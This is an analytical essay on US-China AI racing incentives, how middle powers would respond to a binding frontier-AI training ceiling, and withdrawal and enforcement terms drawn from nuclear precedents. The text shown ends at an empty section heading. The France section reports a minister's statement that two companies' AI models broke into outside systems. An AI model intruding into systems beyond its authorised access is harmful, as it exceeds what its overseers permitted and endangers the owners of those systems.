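The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous the two governments think AI is, as a simple game shows.

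Suppose the United States and China each either hold back on AI or race. Each government values taking the lead at 10 points, falling behind at −20 and an AI catastrophe at −100. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In the low-danger case, the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if one country races and 10 per cent if both do. In the high-danger case, the chances are 20 and 25 per cent.

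| What happens | Result for a government, low danger | Result for a government, high danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the rival holds back | +5 | −10 |
| Both race | −10 | −25 |
| It holds back and the rival races | −25 | −40 |

When the danger is low, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. Goodwill does not solve this prisoner's dilemma. An agreement would need penalties large enough to make racing a worse choice than holding back.

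When the danger is high, a government that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, because a payoff of 0 is better than −10. If it expects the rival to race, it still does better by racing, because −25 is better than −40. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to hold back, and inspections are far more useful than in the prisoner's dilemma.

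Two conditions separate these cases. Write *W* for the value of winning the lead, *L* for the loss from falling behind and *D* for the cost of a catastrophe. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe when one country races and *q* the chance when both do:

- Holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back if *pD* is greater than *W*.
- Racing is the best reply to a rival that races if *L* is greater than (*q* − *p*)*D*.

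The second condition explains why a government that fears AI may race anyway. If its rival's project is already dangerous enough to destroy everyone, joining the race adds little danger, and falling behind would still leave it worse off.

Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds only if both governments think that racing alone would be more dangerous than it is worth, and each can check what the other is doing. Outside experts may well be right about the danger, but the outcome of the game depends on what Trump and Xi believe. Repeated dealings could support restraint even when the danger looks low, since each side could punish cheating later, but not if one side could win the contest permanently by cheating once.

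### Why neither may stop

Mahmood argues that arms control between rivals has worked only when they were roughly equal, or when one decided that it could not win and settled for less. The American and Soviet treaties that capped both sides at the same number of warheads fit this pattern. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a partial exception, because Britain had the largest navy but accepted equality with the United States. But Britain was short of money and faced a richer competitor, and the United States is not in that position with China.

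Mahmood reports that some American policymakers want to extend their lead to as much as two years before negotiating. They expect tighter export controls to persuade China to accept a deal before its position gets worse. But China may expect its position to improve. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thinks they are "probably many years behind", but if Beijing disagrees, each government expects to bargain from a better position later and neither has a reason to sign now.

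China would also have reason to doubt that the United States would stay in an agreement. Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while Iran was keeping to its limits, and a later president could leave an AI agreement just as easily. China could then resume its own AI training, but it might have lost years by then.

So far the American record fits this second view better. In September, fear of catastrophe was high enough to put AI at the top of the agenda for the Washington summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The result was a dialogue and a voluntary pledge. China's record is harder to interpret because it can call for common rules without having to follow them as long as Trump can be relied on to refuse, much as Pakistan could offer to disarm without having to do it while India refused.

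### What would settle it

The United States could test whether China's public statements about AI limits are sincere by proposing an equal ceiling on training, with inspectors inside data centres. If China agreed to admit the inspectors, its statements would look sincere. If it supported the ceiling but rejected the inspectors, they would look more like an attempt to gain a diplomatic advantage over the United States.

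How the United States acts as its lead over China changes would help show whether it would accept limits. Policymakers who want a two-year lead before negotiating should be ready to negotiate once they have it. If they then asked for three years, the lead was their goal and the talk of a later deal was an excuse. If the United States instead offered limits while comfortably ahead, that would be strong evidence for Martin and Kelly's view, because the leader gives up the most when both sides accept the same limit.

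A serious AI accident would test both governments. A government that had come to see racing as too dangerous should accept limits it had previously refused, such as a pause in its largest training runs during negotiations, while one that cared mainly about being ahead would tighten security, blame the other side and carry on. A smaller, earlier test is whether either government uses the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure of its own before the other finds out.

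Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The unresolved issues that Bessent's officials have left for that meeting are about tariffs.

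## Which other AI-capable states show the motives of the nuclear holdouts?

No other AI-capable state has yet had to accept or refuse a binding limit on frontier AI, so we have to infer their likely answers from their motives and their conduct on smaller matters. Russia looks the most likely to refuse, and India the most likely to demand special terms. Israel and Saudi Arabia would probably join but keep their options open. France and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would probably join, and Britain, Japan and South Korea would mostly do what the United States did.

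These forecasts assume an agreement that sets the same ceiling on training runs for every member, places inspectors inside large data centres, and includes both the United States and China. If either country stayed out, most of the nine states would have a good reason to wait before joining.

### Five measures

The nuclear cases suggest five things to look for in each state:

- **Complaint of unequal rules:** officials object that an AI rule, or the supply of chips, favours some states over others. A vote or a refusal counts for more than a speech.
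- **Rival without a trusted protector:** the state fears a hostile or stronger country and has no ally that it trusts to fight for it.
- **Latent AI capability:** the state could break the ceiling soon after deciding to.
- **Dependence on suppliers:** the state could not go on training large models for long if American or Chinese companies stopped selling to it.
- **Domestic lobby:** companies, scientists or soldiers would lose from a limit and can take their case to the head of government.

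These states differ least in their dependence on others. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone. Even South Korea, which has the most advanced chip factories of the nine, buys Nvidia's processors. Israel, the UAE and India have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

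The closest AI has come to the NPT's two unequal classes of member was an export rule that President Biden's administration issued in January 2025. The rule sorted the world into three groups. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were among 18 allies that could buy advanced chips almost freely. India, Israel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were in a middle group, comparable to the NPT's lower class, with a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027. Russia and China could buy none. President Trump's administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

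### What they have signed

All nine except Russia, which Britain had not invited, signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. The declaration set no limits. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign the statement, which Britain said lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. France, India, Japan and South Korea signed it.

A year later, 88 countries and international organisations, including Russia, France and Britain, adopted the New Delhi Declaration, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the declaration as nonbinding and the summit as producing few commitments.

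The texts of autumn 2026 went further. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), issued on 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Of the nine states, only the UAE was on the published list. On 9 November France launched the Paris Call. The first list of signatories, in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), has six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Both texts remain open, so a government missing from either list may only be undecided.

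The one treaty in the set is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which is also open to states outside Europe. It does not limit training, and it lets members exempt their national security work. The convention needs five ratifications to come into force, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records only one, by the European Union in May 2026.

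In December 2025 the UN General Assembly also voted on three resolutions about autonomous weapons, military AI in general, and AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows that each of the nine states voted the same way on the first two. Its summary of the nuclear vote lists the nine countries that voted against but not the 44 that abstained.

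| State | Council of Europe convention | UN votes on autonomous weapons and military AI | UN vote on AI in nuclear command | Call for Control, September 2026 | Paris Call, first list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | Neither opposed nor abstained | Not opposed | No | No |
| France | Through the EU | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against | No | Yes |
| Russia | No | Against both | Against | No | No |
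| Israel | Signed 2024 | Against both | Against | No | No |
| UAE | No | Neither opposed nor abstained | Not opposed | Yes | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Abstained on both | Not opposed | No | No |
| Britain | Signed 2024 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against | No | No |
| Japan | Signed 2025 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Not opposed | No | No |
| South Korea | No | Neither opposed nor abstained | Not opposed | No | No |

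Refusals to sign are better evidence of a state's motives than signatures, because almost none of these texts require a government to give anything up. The column on military votes is the most useful, because only those votes made these states take a position on AI that their armed forces might want.

### India

India has two nuclear-armed rivals, China and Pakistan, and no defence treaty with a great power. It also complains about how the world shares out AI. The first area for action in the New Delhi Declaration is "Democratising AI resources", and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* lists respect for national sovereignty among its points. In his Independence Day speech in August 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India should have its own operating systems, cybersecurity and AI.

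This complaint is milder than India's charge of "nuclear apartheid" against the NPT. India is asking for a bigger share of the technology, which an agreement could provide.

India's voting suggests how it would negotiate an AI agreement. It supported the resolution on military AI but abstained on two of its paragraphs. *India's Explanations of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) records India's position that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, including when it uses AI. In the 2008 nuclear deal, India likewise accepted inspections at civil reactors but kept the right to decide which reactors were civil. Under an AI agreement, it might ask for the right to decide which data centres are civil.

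India's latent capability is moderate. The government says its national AI programme offers Indian developers about 38,000 subsidised processors. If all of them were H100s in one working data centre, they would need about 18 hours to reach the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. But they are of several types and spread among many providers, so it would take much longer. The programme's budget is about $1.25 billion over five years, a tiny fraction of what the biggest American companies spend in a single year.

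The analogy with India's nuclear decision fails in two ways. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor it already had, but the large chip factory being built in Gujarat will make older types of chip that are no use for training frontier models. India also has no AI lobby comparable to Homi Bhabha's atomic scientists, who dealt directly with prime ministers. Its largest technology companies mostly sell services that they can build on other people's models, so a ceiling on training would do them little harm.

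India would therefore probably bargain for an exception rather than refuse outright. Its huge market and its usefulness to Washington against China won it the nuclear exemption, and it still has both.

### France

French leaders talk about technological sovereignty more than almost any other leaders. In June 2025 President Emmanuel Macron called a new partnership between the French developer Mistral and Nvidia "our fight for sovereignty". The partnership was to fill a French data centre with American chips. Four months earlier he had announced €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI, much of it foreign.

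France also has the strongest AI lobby in continental Europe. In November 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in trying to keep binding rules for general-purpose models out of the EU's AI Act. Mistral, advised by a former French digital minister, had lobbied against such rules. France gave way within three months, and the act now puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. So the lobby could delay a limit but not stop it, at least when France's neighbours wanted one.

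Since the summer of 2026, France has pushed for more control. It called the UN Security Council's 23 September meeting on AI, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot says that both companies' models had broken into outside systems that summer, and that it would be naive to think governments know about every such incident.

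The Paris Call commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive findings. It leaves safety standards to "competent national authorities", so no international body could overrule a French regulator. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA complained the text is too weak to enforce. The Élysée's official version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification, which would let inspectors in, among its urgent priorities. The official Canadian version omits it, though this may be only a drafting slip.

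France, like Britain, voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. The resolution, described in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), calls on the nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. France and Britain had already promised this in 2022, so they probably objected to other states writing rules for their nuclear forces. They would want those forces exempt from an AI agreement too.

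France is likely to join an AI agreement that sets an equal ceiling for all countries, even though it stayed out of the NPT in the 1960s. At that time it built a bomb despite American protection, and in 1968 it said it would behave like a member of the treaty without joining. Mistral can't train its models without American chips, whereas de Gaulle could build his bomb without American help. An equal ceiling would also suit France better than the NPT suited most states, because it would hold back American companies more than French ones. France would be much harder to persuade if the agreement froze each country's stock of chips.

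### Russia

President Vladimir Putin said in November 2023 that a Western monopoly in AI was "unacceptable and dangerous", and he has since called for Russian models on grounds of sovereignty. Russia treats NATO as its main rival and has no protector, though it has its own nuclear deterrent.

Russia has opposed limits on military AI more consistently than any other major power except, since 2025, the United States. It voted against all three UN resolutions. In November 2026 the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening. The meeting ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots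 agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States. Because the convention works by consensus, Russia could get its way without walking out.

Russia is more open to cooperation that imposes no limits. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. It also voted in February 2026 for the UN's new scientific panel on AI, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Ukraine abstained because the panel's Russian member helps to run a leading state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. State banks and companies lead AI development in Russia, so the AI lobby and the government are hard to tell apart.

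Among the nuclear holdouts, Russia most resembles North Korea. It already lives under sanctions, has little American trade left to lose and relies increasingly on China. Threatening to cut off Nvidia chips wouldn't pressure Russia, because it already can't legally buy them. But North Korea was close to a bomb when it left the NPT in 2003, while Russia is far from frontier AI. It cannot make advanced chips, and sanctions have driven away many of its engineers. Russia also has nuclear weapons, so it doesn't need AI to deter an invasion.

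An equal ceiling would suit Russia, which is behind in AI and would lose little. The Soviet Union sponsored the NPT when the treaty mainly bound other countries. Inspection would be harder, because Russia is unlikely to let foreigners into its data centres while it is fighting Ukraine. China could probably change Russia's mind by selling it chips only if it joined. Without that pressure, Russia is more likely to refuse than to join.

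### Israel

Israel has supported international texts on civil AI but opposed those on military AI. It signed the Council of Europe convention on the first day and joined the European Union's statement welcoming the UN scientific panel, which its ally the United States had just voted against. But it opposed all three UN resolutions on military AI. Only three states voted against a similar resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). A year later, six states voted against, including Israel.

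Israel fears Iran, has fought it twice since June 2025, and has never had a defence treaty with the United States. Trump's talk of ending military aid gives Israel another reason to rely on itself. Israel's latent AI capability lies more in skilled people than in facilities. Nvidia's largest research centre outside the United States is there, and many Israeli founders of technology companies come from military intelligence. The armed forces are therefore the main user of AI and part of the lobby for it.

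Israel's nuclear history is the best guide to how it would respond to an AI agreement. It would probably avoid an open quarrel with Washington, accept rules on civil AI and keep its military work undeclared, as it has with its nuclear weapons. This would be easier with AI, because a state can sign an agreement and still hide a training run inside an ordinary data centre. Israel could not have signed the NPT without admitting inspectors to Dimona.

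The most important difference from Israel's nuclear program is the supplier. France secretly supplied the Dimona reactor, whereas American companies supply most of Israel's AI chips. The US government could therefore know roughly how many chips Israel has before any inspection. It would not know how Israel was using them, and it has shown little eagerness to ask.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

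The two Gulf states have behaved differently, although both are rivals of Iran, rely on American protection without a treaty as firm as NATO's, and want AI to replace some of their oil income.

The UAE is the only one of the nine states named on the September call for an international institution, which its foreign minister signed. In November it joined a French declaration on protecting children from untested AI models, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). It has also accepted demanding conditions from its supplier. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Even if each were no faster than an H100, that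 many chips could in theory reach the proposed ceiling in about 20 hours.

The UAE made this kind of trade in 2009, when it gave up enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation. It then built four power reactors. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because the UAE had no enrichment or reprocessing plants to lose. An AI agreement would limit an industry the country has already paid for, including a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE will probably join if the agreement protects its supply of chips, and it would then legally hold a large latent capability.

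Saudi Arabia abstained on both UN resolutions and has signed neither the Council of Europe convention nor the September call. Bahrain, which is much smaller and faces the same Iranian threat, signed both the September call and the Paris Call, so the threat alone does not explain Saudi caution. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman himself heads the country's AI lobby. Humain, the AI company he launched in May 2025, plans about six gigawatts of data centres by 2034. It received the same American approval as G42 and accepted the same conditions.

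Saudi Arabia resembles South Korea in the early 1970s, a protected state that doubted its protector and looked for insurance. Saudi Arabia's promise to match an Iranian bomb follows the same logic. Washington could threaten South Korea's reactor loans, but Saudi Arabia has its own money and could turn to Chinese suppliers. Chinese chips are worse and scarce, which makes that threat weaker for now. Saudi Arabia seems most likely to join an AI agreement while keeping other options open.

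### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Protected allies accepted the NPT more readily than states without a protector, and these three have had American protection for decades. But dependence favours whatever the protector wants, which isn't always an agreement. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, then refused the Paris statement alongside the United States. None of the three was listed as a signatory of the September call, which came in the same week that Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). Germany, Canada and Australia also depend on Washington but did sign, so an ally evidently can disagree with Washington over a non-binding text.

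Britain wants a leading role in writing the rules for AI. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), it plans to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges it to help other middle powers cooperate. Its position resembles its own in 1968, when it was a founding member of the NPT and one of the few states the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that set the same ceiling for every state would not give it a similar privilege.

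Japan launched the G7's Hiroshima process on AI in 2023 and signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2025. Its nuclear record suggests it would complain about any unequal clause in an AI agreement but still sign, then take years to ratify.

South Korea's position is the least certain of the three. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the country's government and companies, and the government is paying several teams to build national models. South Korean firms also make most of the advanced memory that AI chips need. This gives the country influence over its suppliers that it lacked in the 1970s, when the United States stopped the South Korean bomb programme. South Korea joined the statement welcoming the UN panel and would probably join an agreement that the United States supported. If public doubts about American protection kept growing, hedging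 would become more likely.

### Judgements

High confidence here means a judgment has about a four in five chance of being right, medium means about two in three, and low means slightly better than even. Confidence is high only for states whose protector's position largely settles the question.

| State | Complaint of unequal rules | Rival without trusted protector | Latent AI capability | Main supplier | Domestic lobby | Likely response | Confidence | Nearest nuclear case |
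|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Strong, mostly about access | Yes | Moderate | United States | Weak | Bargain for an exception | Medium | India |
| France | Some | No | Moderate to high | United States | Strong | Join | Medium | France in the 1960s |
| Russia | Strong | Yes, but has its own deterrent | Low | China | Part of the state | Refuse | Medium | North Korea |
| Israel | Little | Partly | Moderate | United States | Strong, military | Join and hedge | Low | Israel |
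| UAE | Little | Partly | Moderate, rising fast | United States | Part of the state | Join | Medium | UAE in 2009 |
| Saudi Arabia | Little | Partly | Low, rising fast | United States | Part of the state | Join and hedge | Low | South Korea in the 1970s |
| Britain | Little | No | High | United States | Moderate | Join | High | Britain |
| Japan | Little | No | Moderate | United States | Moderate | Join | High | Japan |
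| South Korea | Little | No, with growing doubts | High | United States | Strong | Join | Medium | South Korea in the 1970s |

### Is "sovereign AI" only industrial policy?

A sceptic could say that most of this reads too much into slogans. "Sovereign AI" is partly a sales pitch. Nvidia promotes the idea to governments, and said in August 2025 that it expected more than $20 billion in sovereign AI revenue that year. A government that buys American chips for a national champion probably wants jobs, tax revenue and models that work in its own language, and may not object to a safety limit that also binds its competitors.

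The objection is largely right about France and the Gulf states. A government preparing to defy the United States would be unlikely to make its AI industry depend on American chips and accept American reporting rules to get them. The objection is weaker for Russia, whose leaders present foreign models as a danger to the state, although sanctions would have forced Russia to build its own models anyway.

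But states can also refuse limits for commercial reasons. France tried to weaken the AI Act's safety rules for reasons of industrial policy. The distinction between commercial and security motives matters mainly because other governments can use it to decide what to offer. A state that wants growth may accept a limit in return for access to chips and models. Pakistan turned down offers of that kind because they didn't address its security concerns about India.

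Four observations would help to tell the motives apart:

- **The response to an offer of access.** If a government drops its objections when it gets a firm supply of chips and foreign models, it was bargaining over trade. If it still refuses, it wants independence for its own sake.
- **What it pays for independence.** Companies rarely buy slower chips at a higher price. A government that makes them do so, or keeps a reserve of chips with no customers, is preparing for a cut-off.
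- **The clause it fights.** A trade ministry would mostly attack the ceiling, because the ceiling costs money. A defence ministry would mostly attack inspections.
- **Whether equal limits satisfy it.** India's officials in 1968 expected that no amendment to the NPT would go far enough. A government that keeps finding new objections after each concession has probably already decided.

India is the best place to look for these signs, since its complaints about access fit either motive. If Washington offered India a guaranteed supply of chips in exchange for inspections of its largest civil data centres, India's response would reveal more about its motive than another declaration would.

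## How should an AI agreement treat states that stay out or leave?

If Russia would probably refuse an AI agreement and India would ask for special terms, the drafters need rules for outsiders from the start. The NPT has few such rules. It does not penalise a state for staying out, and a member can leave without returning anything it bought.

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that denies chips to outsiders and, as a last resort, attacks forbidden AI projects. Finke assumes an agreement among China and the NATO countries in which nobody can switch off anyone else's data centres, and asks how members should leave it.

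| | NPT | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 25 years, made permanent in 1995 | Unlimited | Five years to agree on when to relax the limits; failing that, two more years or an end |
| Notice of withdrawal | Three months | 12 months | Four months |
| What a departing state gives up | Nothing | Every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and its equipment for making advanced chips | Nothing specified |
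| Treatment of outsiders | Can buy nuclear goods under inspection | No AI chips, with few exceptions | Pressure to sign |
| Main means of enforcement | Referral to the UN Security Council | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack | Damage to a violator's reputation |

### What outsiders would lose

Scher and colleagues would let members sell AI chips to one another fairly freely but would normally refuse sales to anyone else. Outsiders would also need permission to buy any chip of the 28-nanometre generation or better, which covers the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Even sales of chipmaking equipment between members would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a state could join, build chip factories and then leave.

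States outside the agreement could still rent computing power in members' data centres, under supervision. If milder restrictions failed, the coalition could also end these rentals and cut off those states' access to AI models.

These penalties are much harsher than anything the early nuclear holdouts faced. Nicholas Miller's work on sanctions suggests that such threats work best on dependent states that have not yet started a programme, so members should announce the penalties before anyone refuses. But most of the penalties fall equally on an outsider that trains nothing large and on one racing to train large models. A state that has already lost access to chips, rented computing and models has little reason to hold back. Pakistan was in a similar position after Washington cut off its aid in 1990 and had few threats left. Members would keep more influence if they let outsiders below the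 ceiling rent chips and use models, and stopped both when a state crossed it.

As a last resort, the draft would allow "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military attacks on data centres. Except in an emergency, members would have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first. An attacker would have to announce what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

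The draft sets the threshold for these attacks too low. It treats any unauthorised training above the ceiling as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a state outside the agreement could expose itself to attack by training a model smaller than ones anyone can already download. Setting a higher threshold for force than for sanctions would fix this.

The legal basis for such strikes is also weak. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. Members can promise not to retaliate against each other for strikes, but they can't waive the rights of a state that never joined. The risk would also be unequal. The executive council would begin with only the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. Other governments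 would recognise this as the same two-class membership the NPT has.

### How much notice should a state give?

Finke bases the notice period on one emergency, in which a non-member that had been far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts building a data centre to hold them. Members should be free of the limit before the non-member can overtake them, so Finke recommends four months' notice, the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

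Finke's appendix puts the NPT's notice period at six months, but the treaty's text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), requires three. Correcting this doesn't affect the recommendation, which is based on building times, but it reverses the comparison, because four months is slightly longer than the NPT's notice period.

A bigger difficulty is that the departing state wants a short notice period and the remaining members want a long one. Four months suits a member that needs to respond to an outsider, but it gives the others very little time if that member already has 100,000 chips in working data centres, since it could exceed the ceiling within hours of its notice ending. The Security Council took more than three years to impose sanctions after North Korea's exit. Finke also expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations, but a government that believes its survival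 is at stake will probably accept the damage to its reputation.

Scher and colleagues protect the remaining members instead. During the 12 months, the departing state would have to hand its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to the council's control or destroy them. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they could find in earlier treaties. This requirement would prevent a breakout if the state complied, but a government leaving because it fears a rival is unlikely to disarm first. The United States would have to dismantle most of its AI industry to leave legally. The clause would still have some value. A state that left with its chips would clearly be in breach, so other governments could impose sanctions without arguing about whether it had been entitled to leave.

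If no outsider were capable of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state normally can't leave a treaty that has no such clause unless all the parties agree. The convention makes an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, and Finke thinks the rise of a capable outsider would probably qualify. But drafters who omitted the clause because no such outsider existed would plainly have foreseen that one might appear. A member that left anyway would start the same argument that North Korea did.

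Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty to support having no withdrawal clause. That treaty let members leave on two years' notice without giving a reason, but only after about 14 years. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The precedent therefore supports a fixed period with no exit, which would suit Finke's five-year term, better than it supports a permanent agreement that nobody may leave.

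A reasonable compromise would be 12 months' notice in general, and four months if inspectors confirm that an outsider is building a data centre able to exceed the ceiling. The NPT's drafters took their withdrawal clause from the 1963 test ban treaty and added the duties to notify the Security Council and give reasons. A historian of the negotiations, quoted in Nielsen and Simpson (2004), called these additions a "brake on hasty withdrawal action". They did not slow North Korea in 2003, when it relied on the notice it had retracted ten years earlier (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). An AI agreement should state that a retracted notice is void, and that the notice period stops running if the departing state shuts inspectors out.

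### Taking back what a departing state received

Governments have tried for two decades to make leaving the NPT less profitable. A detailed recent list is the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022), a working paper by twelve states including Germany, Japan and Turkey. It would keep the right to withdraw but limit what a state can gain by using it:

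- Exporters would sell only to buyers who agreed to return the goods on request, along with any bomb material made with them, if they left the treaty or broke their safeguards agreement.
- Anything the state kept would stay under inspection.
- The state would remain answerable for breaches it committed as a member, which the Vienna Convention already implies.

The Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2005 that suppliers could write the right of return into their contracts or the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, or that the Security Council could order it. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left, wanted the Council to pass a binding resolution before another state withdrew. The resolution would treat as a threat to peace either every withdrawal or only those by states that inspectors had already caught cheating. Governments might accept such a rule more easily in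 advance, when they do not yet know whether it will apply to a friendly state.

Almost nothing has come of these ideas. In 2009 the Council only "encouraged" suppliers to seek the return of their goods. In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Ford, a senior American nonproliferation official until 2021, blames several groups of states. He argues that Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey want to keep the option of leaving, and that Russia and China tolerate proliferation that is mainly a problem for Washington. Many non-aligned states also think that making exit harder would make an unfair treaty worse. But Turkey co-sponsored the 2022 paper, which fits Ford's account badly.

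An AI agreement should include its exit terms from the beginning, because they are hard to add later. An amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the members that ratify it, so a state that might want to leave could decline to ratify. The review conferences are no better a route. Flatoff and Kimball report that three in a row have failed to agree on a document.

Ford would allow some withdrawals. He argues that a country such as Poland or South Korea might have a sound reason to leave if American protection collapsed and Russia or China were about to invade. His examples are all American partners, and he wrote before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's inspected plants. A rule that excuses America's friends will not persuade other states. Goldschmidt's narrower version is fairer because it depends on whether the state has cheated.

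AI suppliers could adopt similar terms while few countries can make advanced chips:

| Nuclear measure | AI equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return of reactors and fuel | Leased chips, or chips that stop working without a renewed licence | Reliable locks may take two to five years to develop |
| Return of bomb material made with supplied goods | Surrender of forbidden models trained on supplied chips | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |
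| Inspections that outlast membership | Continued monitoring of data centres that use supplied chips | The state can expel the inspectors |
| An end to nuclear cooperation | An end to rented chips and hosted models | Downloaded models keep working |

Access to hosted models is the easiest benefit to withdraw, because the provider can block a customer within minutes. Members that want to keep this leverage should offer models over the internet and be slow to hand over the weights.

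Buyers would fear that a supplier might use the same controls in an unrelated dispute. Iran lost the benefits of the 2015 deal while it was still complying with the deal's limits. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would need continuing approval from several governments, but any one of those governments could then shut a buyer down by withholding approval. Buyers would be safer if chips kept working unless several governments agreed to disable them.

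### Do attacks stop forbidden programmes?

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had started up. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that the raid set off a secret weapons programme. Until then, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without a firm decision to do so. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later it was close to success when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it.

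Braut-Hegghammer judges that Osirak was poorly suited to producing plutonium, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it. The raid replaced this visible risk with a secret weapons program. That makes it less convincing to defend the raid on the grounds that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and that any delay was worth having.

Syria turned out differently from Iraq. After Israel destroyed its reactor in September 2007, Syria cleared the site and is not known to have built another. It had depended on North Korean help and had a much smaller nuclear workforce than Iraq. Civil war broke out less than four years later, so nobody can tell whether Syria would have tried again.

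*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers attacks on nuclear programmes that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack, or consider it, when they had fought the other country before, when it was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policies. The damage they were likely to suffer in a conflict made little difference. The study doesn't assess whether attacks work. For an AI agreement, it suggests that members would use force against their enemies but find reasons to spare their friends, whatever its terms required.

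Scher and colleagues cite other precedents, including the 2025 strikes on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither is encouraging. The strikes on Iran left inspectors unable to account for its most highly enriched uranium. After the 1998 bombing, UN inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years. Investigators later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

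A country that imports its chips would be in Syria's position, because an attack on a data centre would do lasting damage if suppliers then refused to replace the chips. A country that makes its own chips would be closer to Iraq's position, since it would have the people and factories to start again in secret. In either case, an attack would come too late if the state had already trained the model and copied it elsewhere.

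### Could the threat of sabotage deter an AI project?

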